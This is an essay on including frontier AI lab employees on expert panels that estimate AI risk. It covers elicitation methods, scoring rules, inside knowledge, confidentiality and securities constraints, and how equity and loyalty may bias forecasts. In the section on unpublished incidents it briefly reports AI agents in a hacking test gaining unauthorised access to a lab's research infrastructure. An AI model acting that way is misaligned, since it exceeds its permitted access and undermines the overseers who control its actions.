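# Frontier AI lab employees on expert panels about AI risk

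## What is an AI risk elicitation, and who counts as a lab employee?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting quantified judgments from selected experts where data are lacking. Regulators use it to estimate, for instance, how strongly an earthquake might shake a nuclear plant. In an AI risk elicitation, experts estimate what AI systems will be able to do, what harm they may cause, and how likely a catastrophe is. Many of the people who know the newest systems best work for frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These employees may know things that no outsider knows, but their finances, loyalties and careers may also give them a stake in the answer. Anyone who convenes a panel on AI risk therefore has to decide whether to invite them and how to treat their estimates.

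### How an elicitation runs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used expert elicitation. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, divides the work into ten steps. The organisers define the problem, choose the experts and write a plan. They assemble a common set of data, refine the questions with the experts and train them to recognise common errors of judgment. The experts then give their judgments, the organisers combine and document them, and reviewers follow the whole process from the start. The NRC treats elicitation as a fallback for when data can't be collected. The stated aim is to represent "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views". Much of the technical community for frontier AI works at frontier labs, so a panel without lab employees would not represent the same community.

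Most AI risk elicitations are less involved than the NRC's workshops. One common form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries, which ran from September to November 2025. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Relevant roles included those at AI research labs, government agencies, think tanks and universities.

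The researchers gave the panel standard definitions of 24 risks and a five-level scale of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Six experts had first tested a draft by thinking aloud as they worked through it. After this pilot, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. In the first round, each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels for each risk within their expertise, and could explain their answers in writing. In the second round, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymised explanations, and could revise their own answers. The third round repeated this, and 214 people completed all three. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations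 and governments carry on as they are. More than a million deaths, for example, would count as catastrophic.

The choice of average affects how much a few panelists can move the result. Suppose nine of ten panelists answer 2% and the tenth answers 60%. The mean is 7.8%, while the median, the middle answer, is 2%. A few lab employees with unusual views could therefore shift the mean a good deal without changing the median.

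The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, usually uses medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The organisers chose them for accuracy across many subjects, so they don't necessarily know much about AI.

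LEAP also pays for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

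*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A panelist who believes 10% but states 30% raises the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13. But Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can reward exaggeration. A more basic difficulty is that the Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and many questions about AI risk will not be resolved in time.

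### Three kinds of question

Some questions concern what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. These are usually resolvable, meaning the answer will become known under rules the organisers fix in advance. In late 2025 LEAP's panelists forecast the best score an AI model would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI performance on benchmarks outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. An employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased model may know more than everyone else about such a question.

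LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, had a longer horizon but resolved early. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. A panelist who had said 30% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.49, and one who had said 81% about 0.04. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety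 writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. An employee in Alpöge's position was better placed than those forecasters to predict the proof, and was also producing the result being forecast.

That overlap becomes the central difficulty when the question is about the lab's own conduct, such as whether a named lab will release its next model before outside testers have finished examining it. Its employees may know the schedule, and some of them can change it. A pessimistic answer also, in effect, criticizes their employer. Broader questions often include this kind of question, so a lab employee who answers them is also assessing their employer. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was "competitive dynamics", the danger that developers racing each other release unsafe systems, and the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic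 harm under business as usual. The same experts also rated how far the developers of general-purpose AI are responsible for dealing with each risk.

Forecasts of long-run catastrophe are hard to check. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. No one can check that figure in time to act on it, and no one would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction happened. A shorter horizon only partly solves the problem. The Delphi study's five-year window closes in September 2030, but its catastrophic level also covers harms such as a global collapse of democracy, and careful readers could disagree about whether one had occurred.

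For some questions, LEAP's organisers get around this by using the panel's later opinion as the answer. They ask, for example, what share of LEAP panelists will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. This gives an answer on a known date, but it also means that adding or removing lab employees from the panel could change which forecasts turn out to be right.

The argument for inviting lab employees therefore depends on the question. If it is about a benchmark score due within a year, they may know the deciding fact, and the result will soon reveal any bias in their answers. They know the most about their own lab's conduct, but they also have the most reason to protect it. If the question is about extinction by 2100, knowing last month's test results helps little, and a biased answer can go uncorrected for decades.

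### Who counts as a lab employee?

A lab employee is someone who currently works for a frontier lab, and an outside expert is someone with relevant expertise who does not. Both definitions are incomplete without a list of frontier labs and a definition of "works for."

Murphy and colleagues define "top AI labs" as the ten labs behind the 20 most compute-intensive models in a public table kept by the research group Epoch AI. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone can apply this rule, so the organisers don't have to argue about labs' reputations. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so the rule can exclude a lab that builds strong models with less compute.

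Even within LEAP, who counts as a lab employee depends on the purpose. For recruitment, the organisers listed 20 labs using the compute ranking and a public leaderboard of model performance, then invited core contributors to those labs' recent models. When they describe the panel, they count the people at five leading companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Their "industry" category is wider, and for it they also invited technical staff from heavily funded firms such as Databricks and the self-driving car company Waymo, which do not build frontier language models of their own. Lab employees are therefore only some of LEAP's industry panelists, and a result about the whole category may not hold for them.

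LEAP decides who works for a lab by the primary affiliation panelists report when they enrol. A professor who spends one day a week at a lab but names the university as primary is counted as an academic. The organisers used a much broader, deliberately over-inclusive test for ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. That test counted anyone who had ever had funding ties to the movement, or whose employer had, as well as anyone who publicly endorsed it or worked on AI safety. An equally broad test for labs would include grantees, many former employees and perhaps whole university departments. Neither breadth is wrong in itself, but the difference matters when comparing the two groups.

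Some hard cases involve people who are clearly employees but speak from different positions within a lab. When the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts "lab leaders" with its panel, it compares public statements by people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the panel's medians. Executives make such statements in front of investors, regulators and recruits. A research engineer who fills in a confidential survey has no public position to defend and may have looked more closely at the latest test results. A safety researcher may have seen a model misbehave in testing, and may have taken the job because they already thought the risk was high. Someone on a product team is more likely to know release dates and how customers use the model.

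Some people outside the definition have much in common with those inside it. A contractor who owns no shares in a lab but spends a month probing its unreleased model can have more recent inside information than an employee in the sales department. Grantees take a lab's money but may never see anything unreleased. Former employees who keep equity have lost their access but still gain if the company does well, and a rule based only on current employment would group them with the outside experts. Academics can be close to a lab's work without holding a post there. Williams reports that Alpöge announced another major result, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, jointly with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, but sorting by employer would put the two men in different groups.

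No single definition of "lab employee" will capture a panelist's access, financial ties and obligations all at once. It seems best to use the term only for current employees, since current employment is easy to check, and to ask every panelist separately about access to unreleased models, equity or funding from a lab, and confidentiality duties. The NRC wants experts to disclose potential conflicts of interest up front, including those that are only apparent.

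### Facts, probabilities and viewpoints

A panelist can supply facts, judge probabilities, or represent a viewpoint. The NRC separates these roles more strictly than AI surveys do. Its "resource experts" present data and explain the data's limits but make no judgments about the question. "Proponent experts" make those judgments and defend them against challenge, and separate integrators combine the results. In the NRC's 2018 guidance on earthquake studies, proponents are more like advocates, arguing for a particular model before a separate team that weighs the arguments and makes the judgments.

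In a typical AI survey, one person fills several roles by giving both a number and a rationale. A lab employee might use the rationale to report how the company tests its models, which is a matter of fact, or to explain why colleagues trust the company's safety plan, which is a viewpoint the panel may well want to hear. The panel can use either contribution without counting that person's probability. The NRC tells its experts that they serve as individuals and do not represent their employers, but it also warns that people find it hard to switch completely from one role to another.

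Asking panelists to supply facts and make forecasts in the same role has already caused a problem for LEAP's organisers. Several of their panelists skip questions because they have inside information, so the panel loses both their facts and their forecasts on the questions they know most about.

An organiser who has settled who counts as a lab employee has six main options, some of which can be combined:

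1. Include lab employees on the same terms as everyone else and count their answers equally.
2. Include them and disclose their affiliations, so that readers can see who works where.
3. Report their answers separately, beside those of the outside experts.
4. Reweight the answers, counting some more and others less so that the panel matches a target population.
5. Hear lab employees as non-voting informants, who give the panel facts and arguments but whose own estimates do not count.
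6. Exclude them, and rely on outside experts and public information.

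## What do lab employees know, and what are they free to say?

Every option on that list except exclusion assumes that lab employees know something outside experts do not. During 2026 the labs published a good deal of previously internal material, much of which can be dated. We can use those dates to estimate how far ahead of the public an employee was, and on which questions the lead would have mattered.

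### Unreleased models

The best-documented case is a model that OpenAI began training on August 28, 2026. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also credited it with resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI released the wider set of results on October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, less than six weeks after training began. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) links to several of the manuscripts. The earliest are dated September 23, so outsiders saw them about two weeks after they were finished.

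Learning of a result even a few weeks early can give lab employees an advantage in forecasting. Anyone at OpenAI who knew of the Navier–Stokes result before the company announced it could have answered LEAP's question about the Millennium problems with near certainty.

Outside experts' knowledge did little to make up for their lack of access. Aaronson, a computer scientist, is married to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The October release included a proof of it. Another result answered a question Aaronson had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

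But OpenAI wrote in September that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians too. An employee who made a forecast on August 1 would probably have been about as wrong as everyone else. By mid-September, the same employee would have made a much more accurate forecast than outsiders, because they had seen the results.

Publication didn't remove all of that lead. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. The company released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. It said that a result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, but that one of the most important, on the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure. A forecaster estimating how soon the next hard problem will be solved would want to see the failures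 and the actual amount of computing used, but in October only OpenAI's staff could see them.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. In this case, outsiders have known that such models exist since the report came out on November 24, but they still don't know what the tests found.

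This kind of knowledge is most relevant to questions about a lab's conduct. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Any employee who heard about either decision when the company made it had good reason to expect a later release well before an outside expert did.

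### Internal trends

Employees can also watch measurements that a lab takes on every model it trains. The most informative one to become public so far is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that in fact came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

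*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss means better prediction. The same quantity also goes by the name log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure, taken on a set of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the decision to publish took some thought, because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

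Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss and found a break in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Before the break, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months between the break and OpenAI's post, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An outside expert who extended the old line would have expected a fall of less than 0.02.

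The lead was at most nine months, and probably less. It takes several models to establish a new trend, so nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of it in February. Some outsiders also think the public evidence was good enough. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw points out that at about the time of the break, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had publicly described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. gw's default hypothesis, which gw doesn't claim to have proved, is that a backlog of ordinary research explains most of the jump.

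A thread that another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, began in 2024 contains a similar argument about Anthropic. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and outsiders can see this without internal data because it shows in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on public benchmarks.

So a careful outsider could have got the direction right, but the size and reliability of the change were harder to guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text. The models also split text into tokens differently, which can affect the score. An OpenAI researcher could rerun the measurement on other text to check whether the curve keeps its shape, but everyone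 else has to judge from the published chart.

This knowledge helps with forecasting AI capabilities over the next year or so, as in LEAP's questions on benchmark scores. It would also have helped with LEAP's question about the pace of AI progress, but less, because that question runs to 2030.

### Unpublished incidents

On July 19, 2026, during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, AI agents used the work of other agents to gain unauthorised access to OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI eventually posted a brief report. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) linked to it around November 10, sixteen weeks after the breach.

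If a panel had met in September to estimate how often AI agents break into systems they are not supposed to touch, the outside experts would have counted the public incidents and treated the total as a rate. An OpenAI employee who knew about the July 19 incident would have known that the count was too low, and might have known about near misses that no company would ever write up. The same employee could also have better estimated how long labs take to disclose such incidents.

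We can't tell from one incident how many others remain unpublished, but it means that a frequency estimated from public reports should be read as a minimum, and that someone inside a lab may be able to say roughly how much too low the estimate is.

### Where the lead runs out

Working at a lab is a poor proxy for having any of this knowledge. According to KIberblick's summary of Pachocki's post, once OpenAI had moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Someone who followed the thread knew that something remarkable was happening, but a colleague in sales, or in a research team with its own channels, may have learned about it from the newspapers. A lab that worries about leaks also has reason to restrict its most sensitive results to the people who need them.

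Employees of one lab also can't see another lab's internal data. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share data of this kind. Until November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic might have known only their own lab's loss curve. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve on December 4, twelve days after OpenAI's post. Both curves were then public. An employee who joined a panel in October for their knowledge of pretraining would have had much less to add by Christmas.

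The barrier between labs limits how well employees can answer questions about the whole industry, such as whether any company's model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. An employee whose lab has just passed the test knows the answer, but one whose lab has just failed it knows very little, because three or four competitors may be about to succeed. An outside evaluator who has seen data from several labs may be better placed than either employee, if the labs permit the evaluator to use it. For an earlier report, METR had access to internal Anthropic data but, as dprkay observes, could share almost none of it.

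Access to a lab's measurements doesn't necessarily let an employee predict their consequences. Pachocki, the chief scientist, has access to the complete record. He expects further capabilities that change the field when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but KIberblick reports that he doesn't know which ones they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

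Internal data can even mislead. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss does not measure those stages, so an employee who relied on the loss curve in 2024 would have predicted stagnation.

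Long-run harm is even harder to judge from inside a lab. Some of Mills's insider sources believe the problem of controlling the most advanced models can be solved, while others aren't convinced and want companies to stop training new ones. They are all much closer to the evidence than any outside expert, but they disagree about what it means. Whether a catastrophe happens by 2050 depends on control methods that no one has invented, and on what governments and companies do, including companies that may not exist yet.

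### Insiders who bet

There are signs that some people are making money from inside information, as we would expect if it helps with forecasting. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 20%. Someone who knows that the event will happen can buy at 20 cents and make 80 cents on each contract.

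Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a report that WIRED published in February 2026. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff that the company had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. Separately, the data firm Unusual Whales had searched Polymarket's public ledger for bets on events at OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never traded again.

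Nobody has shown that lab employees owned these accounts. Unusual Whales was looking for trades that fit the profile of an insider, and a new account that bets heavily and loses attracts less attention than one that wins. Still, the dismissal shows that at least one employee thought confidential knowledge was worth using this way, and the cluster before the browser launch is hard to explain as luck.

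The bets were about when products would launch and what would happen to a chief executive, which are near-term questions about a company's conduct. Profits from these bets are not evidence that employees can forecast extinction, or even next year's accidents.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the theory that their bets carry a "signal". A market price can reflect that signal even if the trader never explains the bet. OpenAI says its staff may not use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". LEAP pays for accuracy, so an employee who wins a prize for a forecast based on an unpublished test result is arguably also using confidential information for personal gain, on a smaller scale. An organiser could exclude lab employees from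 the prizes, but this would remove the incentive that proper scoring rules give them.

### Contracts, securities law and reprisal

The most common restraint is the confidentiality agreement that employees sign when they join. It typically covers unpublished results, plans and methods, and it still applies when a survey is anonymous or serves a good cause.

Agreements signed on leaving have been more controversial. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees they were released from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. They still had to protect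 confidential information. Panels therefore have reason to ask former employees what they have signed, since someone who had left OpenAI in 2023 could have looked like an independent expert while bound by a promise they weren't allowed to mention.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked five AI companies whether their agreements could deter staff from disclosing concerns about safety. Three answered. Two said they had clauses that limit public disclosure but leave employees free to speak internally or to regulators, and one of these two added that it used non-disparagement terms only where they were mutual. The third said it had no such restrictions. These are the companies' own descriptions, and employees who have read their contracts might describe them differently.

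Securities law is another reason for caution at labs that are listed or preparing to list. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, and Mills mentions that Anthropic has now gone public. US law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust, and it can also apply to someone who passes such information to a trader in return for a personal benefit. Filling in a survey is neither of these, but an unreleased model's results could plausibly move a share price, and an employee can't know who will read the panel's answers before they are published. The law also restricts what a company may say to stir up interest in its shares before selling them, so whether a lab is listed or preparing to list, a company lawyer's easiest advice is to say nothing.

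A lab may also require staff to get approval for outside activities. Approval can protect the employee, but it gives the employer some control over who sits on the panel. A communications department is more likely to approve someone it trusts to be discreet.

Fear of reprisal can keep employees quiet even without a written rule. Mills doesn't name the researcher whose warnings the article quotes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that seeks better protection for people who work in AI, has designed a survey with this fear in mind. Employees of six companies can answer questions about what concerns they could raise, through which channels, and what stops them. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and a private network, makes every question optional and doesn't require them to name their employer. It has said it will publish a report. The answers would be more direct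 evidence of how free lab employees feel to speak than the companies' policies are.

Any anonymous panel of lab employees will have to keep impostors out, as AIWI's survey does. AIWI asks questions that only people in the industry could answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how respondents move through the form. It promises in the survey invitation that it collects no metadata, but explains further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Perhaps the two statements can be reconciled, but a nervous employee would notice the discrepancy. An expert panel has to check more than AIWI does, because it needs to establish what its members know as well as where they work.

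### Does whistleblower law cover a survey?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some lab employees who report danger. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent a covered employee from making certain disclosures, and may not retaliate against an employee who makes them. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to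 someone within the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

An expert panel run by a university or a non-profit is not one of these recipients, and a probability is not usually a report of a specific danger. A safety researcher who writes "15% by 2035" on a form has stated an opinion, and SB 53 would not obviously protect them if their employer objected. It might protect them if a federal agency convened the panel and they used the comment box to describe a particular hazard, because that would look much more like a report to a federal authority. A careful researcher would still want a lawyer's view first.

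The labs' own policies don't fill the gap. Four companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about their policies. Most of the policies cover credible safety concerns even where no one has broken a rule, and three companies said they fully protect disclosures to outside parties when internal channels fail. The question listed regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. But one of the three cited a clause about government agencies that enforce the law to explain its answer, and the fourth company said it protects outside disclosure only to a competent regulator. All these policies are for people who have a concern to report. A panelist asked for a forecast is in a different position and should assume that whistleblower protection does not apply.

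### How a probability gives away a secret

A lab employee's numerical forecast can reveal confidential information even without an explanation. Suppose a panel asks every month how likely it is that any AI model will pass a certain difficult test by the end of the year. A lab employee answers 20% in March and 90% in April, without explanation, and nothing relevant has happened in public between the two answers.

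An increase from 20% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 9 to 1, a factor of 36. To justify that change, a well-calibrated forecaster would need evidence 36 times as likely to turn up if some model is going to pass as if none is. Few things that a lab employee could learn in a month would be that strong, but a passing score by their own lab's unreleased model is one of them.

A reader who knows where the employee works can take the inference further. Say the reader had put the chance that this lab's model had already passed at 15%. If it had, the employee would very likely raise their forecast this sharply, say with probability 80%. If it had not, a jump like this would be rare, say 2%. By Bayes' rule the chance that the model has passed is now

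(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.02) ≈ 0.88.

The reader is 88% sure of the test result even though the employee has not disclosed it. The inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change considerably. If jumps not caused by a secret were five times as common, the reader would still be 59% sure.

How much an employee's answer gives away depends on how the panel reports its results. In a panel of 20, one person's move from 20% to 90% raises the mean by 3.5 points and may not change the median. If the organisers publish a separate mean for lab employees and there are only two of them, the same move raises that mean by 35 points. A Delphi study like the one Saeri and colleagues ran shows every participant a histogram, so the whole panel would see a lone answer at 90%, though without a name.

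Employees can also reveal information by declining to answer. If an employee answers every question except the one about next month's model, the omission suggests that there is something to know. It is safer to decide in advance to skip a whole class of questions, such as all those about the employee's own lab, whether or not they know anything about a particular one.

### What the panel loses

Faced with this, an employee can decline the question, answer it from public facts alone, or give a number and keep the reasons private.

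Some of LEAP's panelists already decline to answer. This shrinks the sample and also biases it, because the people who drop out are the ones who know the most. Such non-response bias can hide the knowledge that the organisers hoped to find. Suppose three of ten lab employees have seen a decisive test result and believe that the chance of some event is 95%, while the other seven haven't seen it and believe 30%. If all ten answered, their mean would be 49.5%. Without the three informed employees it would be 30%, and an analyst who compared the remaining seven with the outside experts might conclude that working at a lab makes no difference to forecasts.

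Employees who answer only from public facts can stay on the panel, but they have to set aside what they know privately, which people do badly. Someone who has watched a model solve a problem will find it hard to recall how unlikely that seemed a month earlier. The scoring rule also discourages such answers. Under the Brier score, an employee who believes 90% but reports a public-facts estimate of 30% raises their expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.45. The organiser can at least make the answer honest by openly asking what the employee would say if they knew only what has been published. The panel then gets a well-informed outsider's forecast, which is useful but isn't why it invited the employee.

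Giving a number without reasons preserves the most information but causes the most trouble in discussion. The later rounds of a Delphi study are supposed to improve the answers because participants read one another's reasons. If they see only "90%", they can defer to it, which lets an unexamined claim move the panel, or ignore it and lose whatever evidence was behind it. They also can't tell how much evidence there is, since three answers of 90% from one lab could be three independent judgments or one test result counted three times.

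Employees who feel awkward giving a probability without a reason may cite public evidence for a belief they formed from private information. For instance, an employee might justify a 90% estimate with last year's benchmark trend when it is actually based on a recent internal result. The outside experts will correctly find that the trend doesn't support 90% and persuade the panel to lower its estimate.

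## How might equity, loyalty and shared belief affect their answers?

Contracts and secrecy limit what lab employees can say, but their jobs may also affect what they believe. The four most important influences are the shares they own, their careers and loyalties, the convictions that drew them to the work, and the departure of colleagues who came to disagree. One influence may raise an employee's forecast of what AI will be able to do but lower their estimate of the harm, while another may raise both. Critics often overlook these differences when they group the influences together as "industry bias" and assume that it makes employees play down danger.

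### Equity

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes its figures from the final prospectus. Employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest, covering another 1.03 billion. At the offer price of $83, these were worth $232.5 billion before tax and the cost of exercising the options, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The options cost little to exercise, with an average exercise price of $2.91 per share, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026).

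Any one panelist's equity could be far from the average, because former employees presumably hold some of the pool and early staff hold far more than recent hires. Cameron cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million in equity and that 600 early ones have more than $100 million.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, but its staff have still been able to sell shares. In August 2026 the company bought back about $7 billion of their shares at a valuation of $852 billion (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). Former employees could sell too, according to Darth Sahara (2026, *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*). Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out a combined $14 billion before that, according to Wilson (2026, *AI liquidity*).

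A lab's shares are worth more if investors expect its models to become very capable, and less if they expect strict regulation, lawsuits or a forced halt to training. Equity should therefore push employees' capability forecasts up and their risk estimates down, most strongly for those with a lot of unsold stock. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), at $81.91 the following Tuesday. Someone with the average holding lost about $8 million on paper in three trading days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes how the company's filing sets later dates for the resale of restricted shares. Many employees therefore can't sell immediately, and they have good reason to care about the price until they can.

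A stock grant may discourage candour while an employee waits to sell the shares, but encourage it afterwards. Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of stock at the offer price, and nothing that happens to the company now will reduce that sum. An engineer who has sold $10 million of shares can also afford to annoy a manager or resign.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). This reduces their personal stake, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

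### Career and loyalty

Employees who don't care about the share price may still feel pressure from their colleagues. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes video testimonials in which current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, collected the videos, so the speakers were probably more worried than most of their colleagues, but they were describing something that an employee would notice every week.

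Career incentives and loyalty are likely to raise lab employees' capability forecasts, especially for their own lab, because it is easier to tell a team that its next model will succeed than that it will be a year late. The same pressures are likely to lower their risk estimates, most of all on questions about the lab's conduct, where a high estimate amounts to criticism of colleagues.

Some staff have feared retaliation for speaking about serious risks. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from it, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An anonymous questionnaire removes much of that fear, but it does less to reduce the effect of loyalty, which people feel even when their answers are anonymous.

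In some jobs, the incentives can favor high risk estimates rather than low ones. A safety team gets money and computing power because the company thinks the dangers are serious, so a member who concluded that they were small would weaken the case for the team's budget. The effect of loyalty also depends on what the employer says. Anthropic's chief executive warns about AI risk in public, so an Anthropic employee who gives a high estimate may simply be agreeing with the boss. Giving the same estimate would take more independence at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger.

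### Belief in the mission

Many lab employees had strong views about AI before they were hired. Someone who expects progress to stall has little reason to join a company trying to build machines more capable than people, while those who fear the technology may join hoping to make it safer. This self-selection should make lab employees' capability forecasts and risk estimates higher than those of outside experts.

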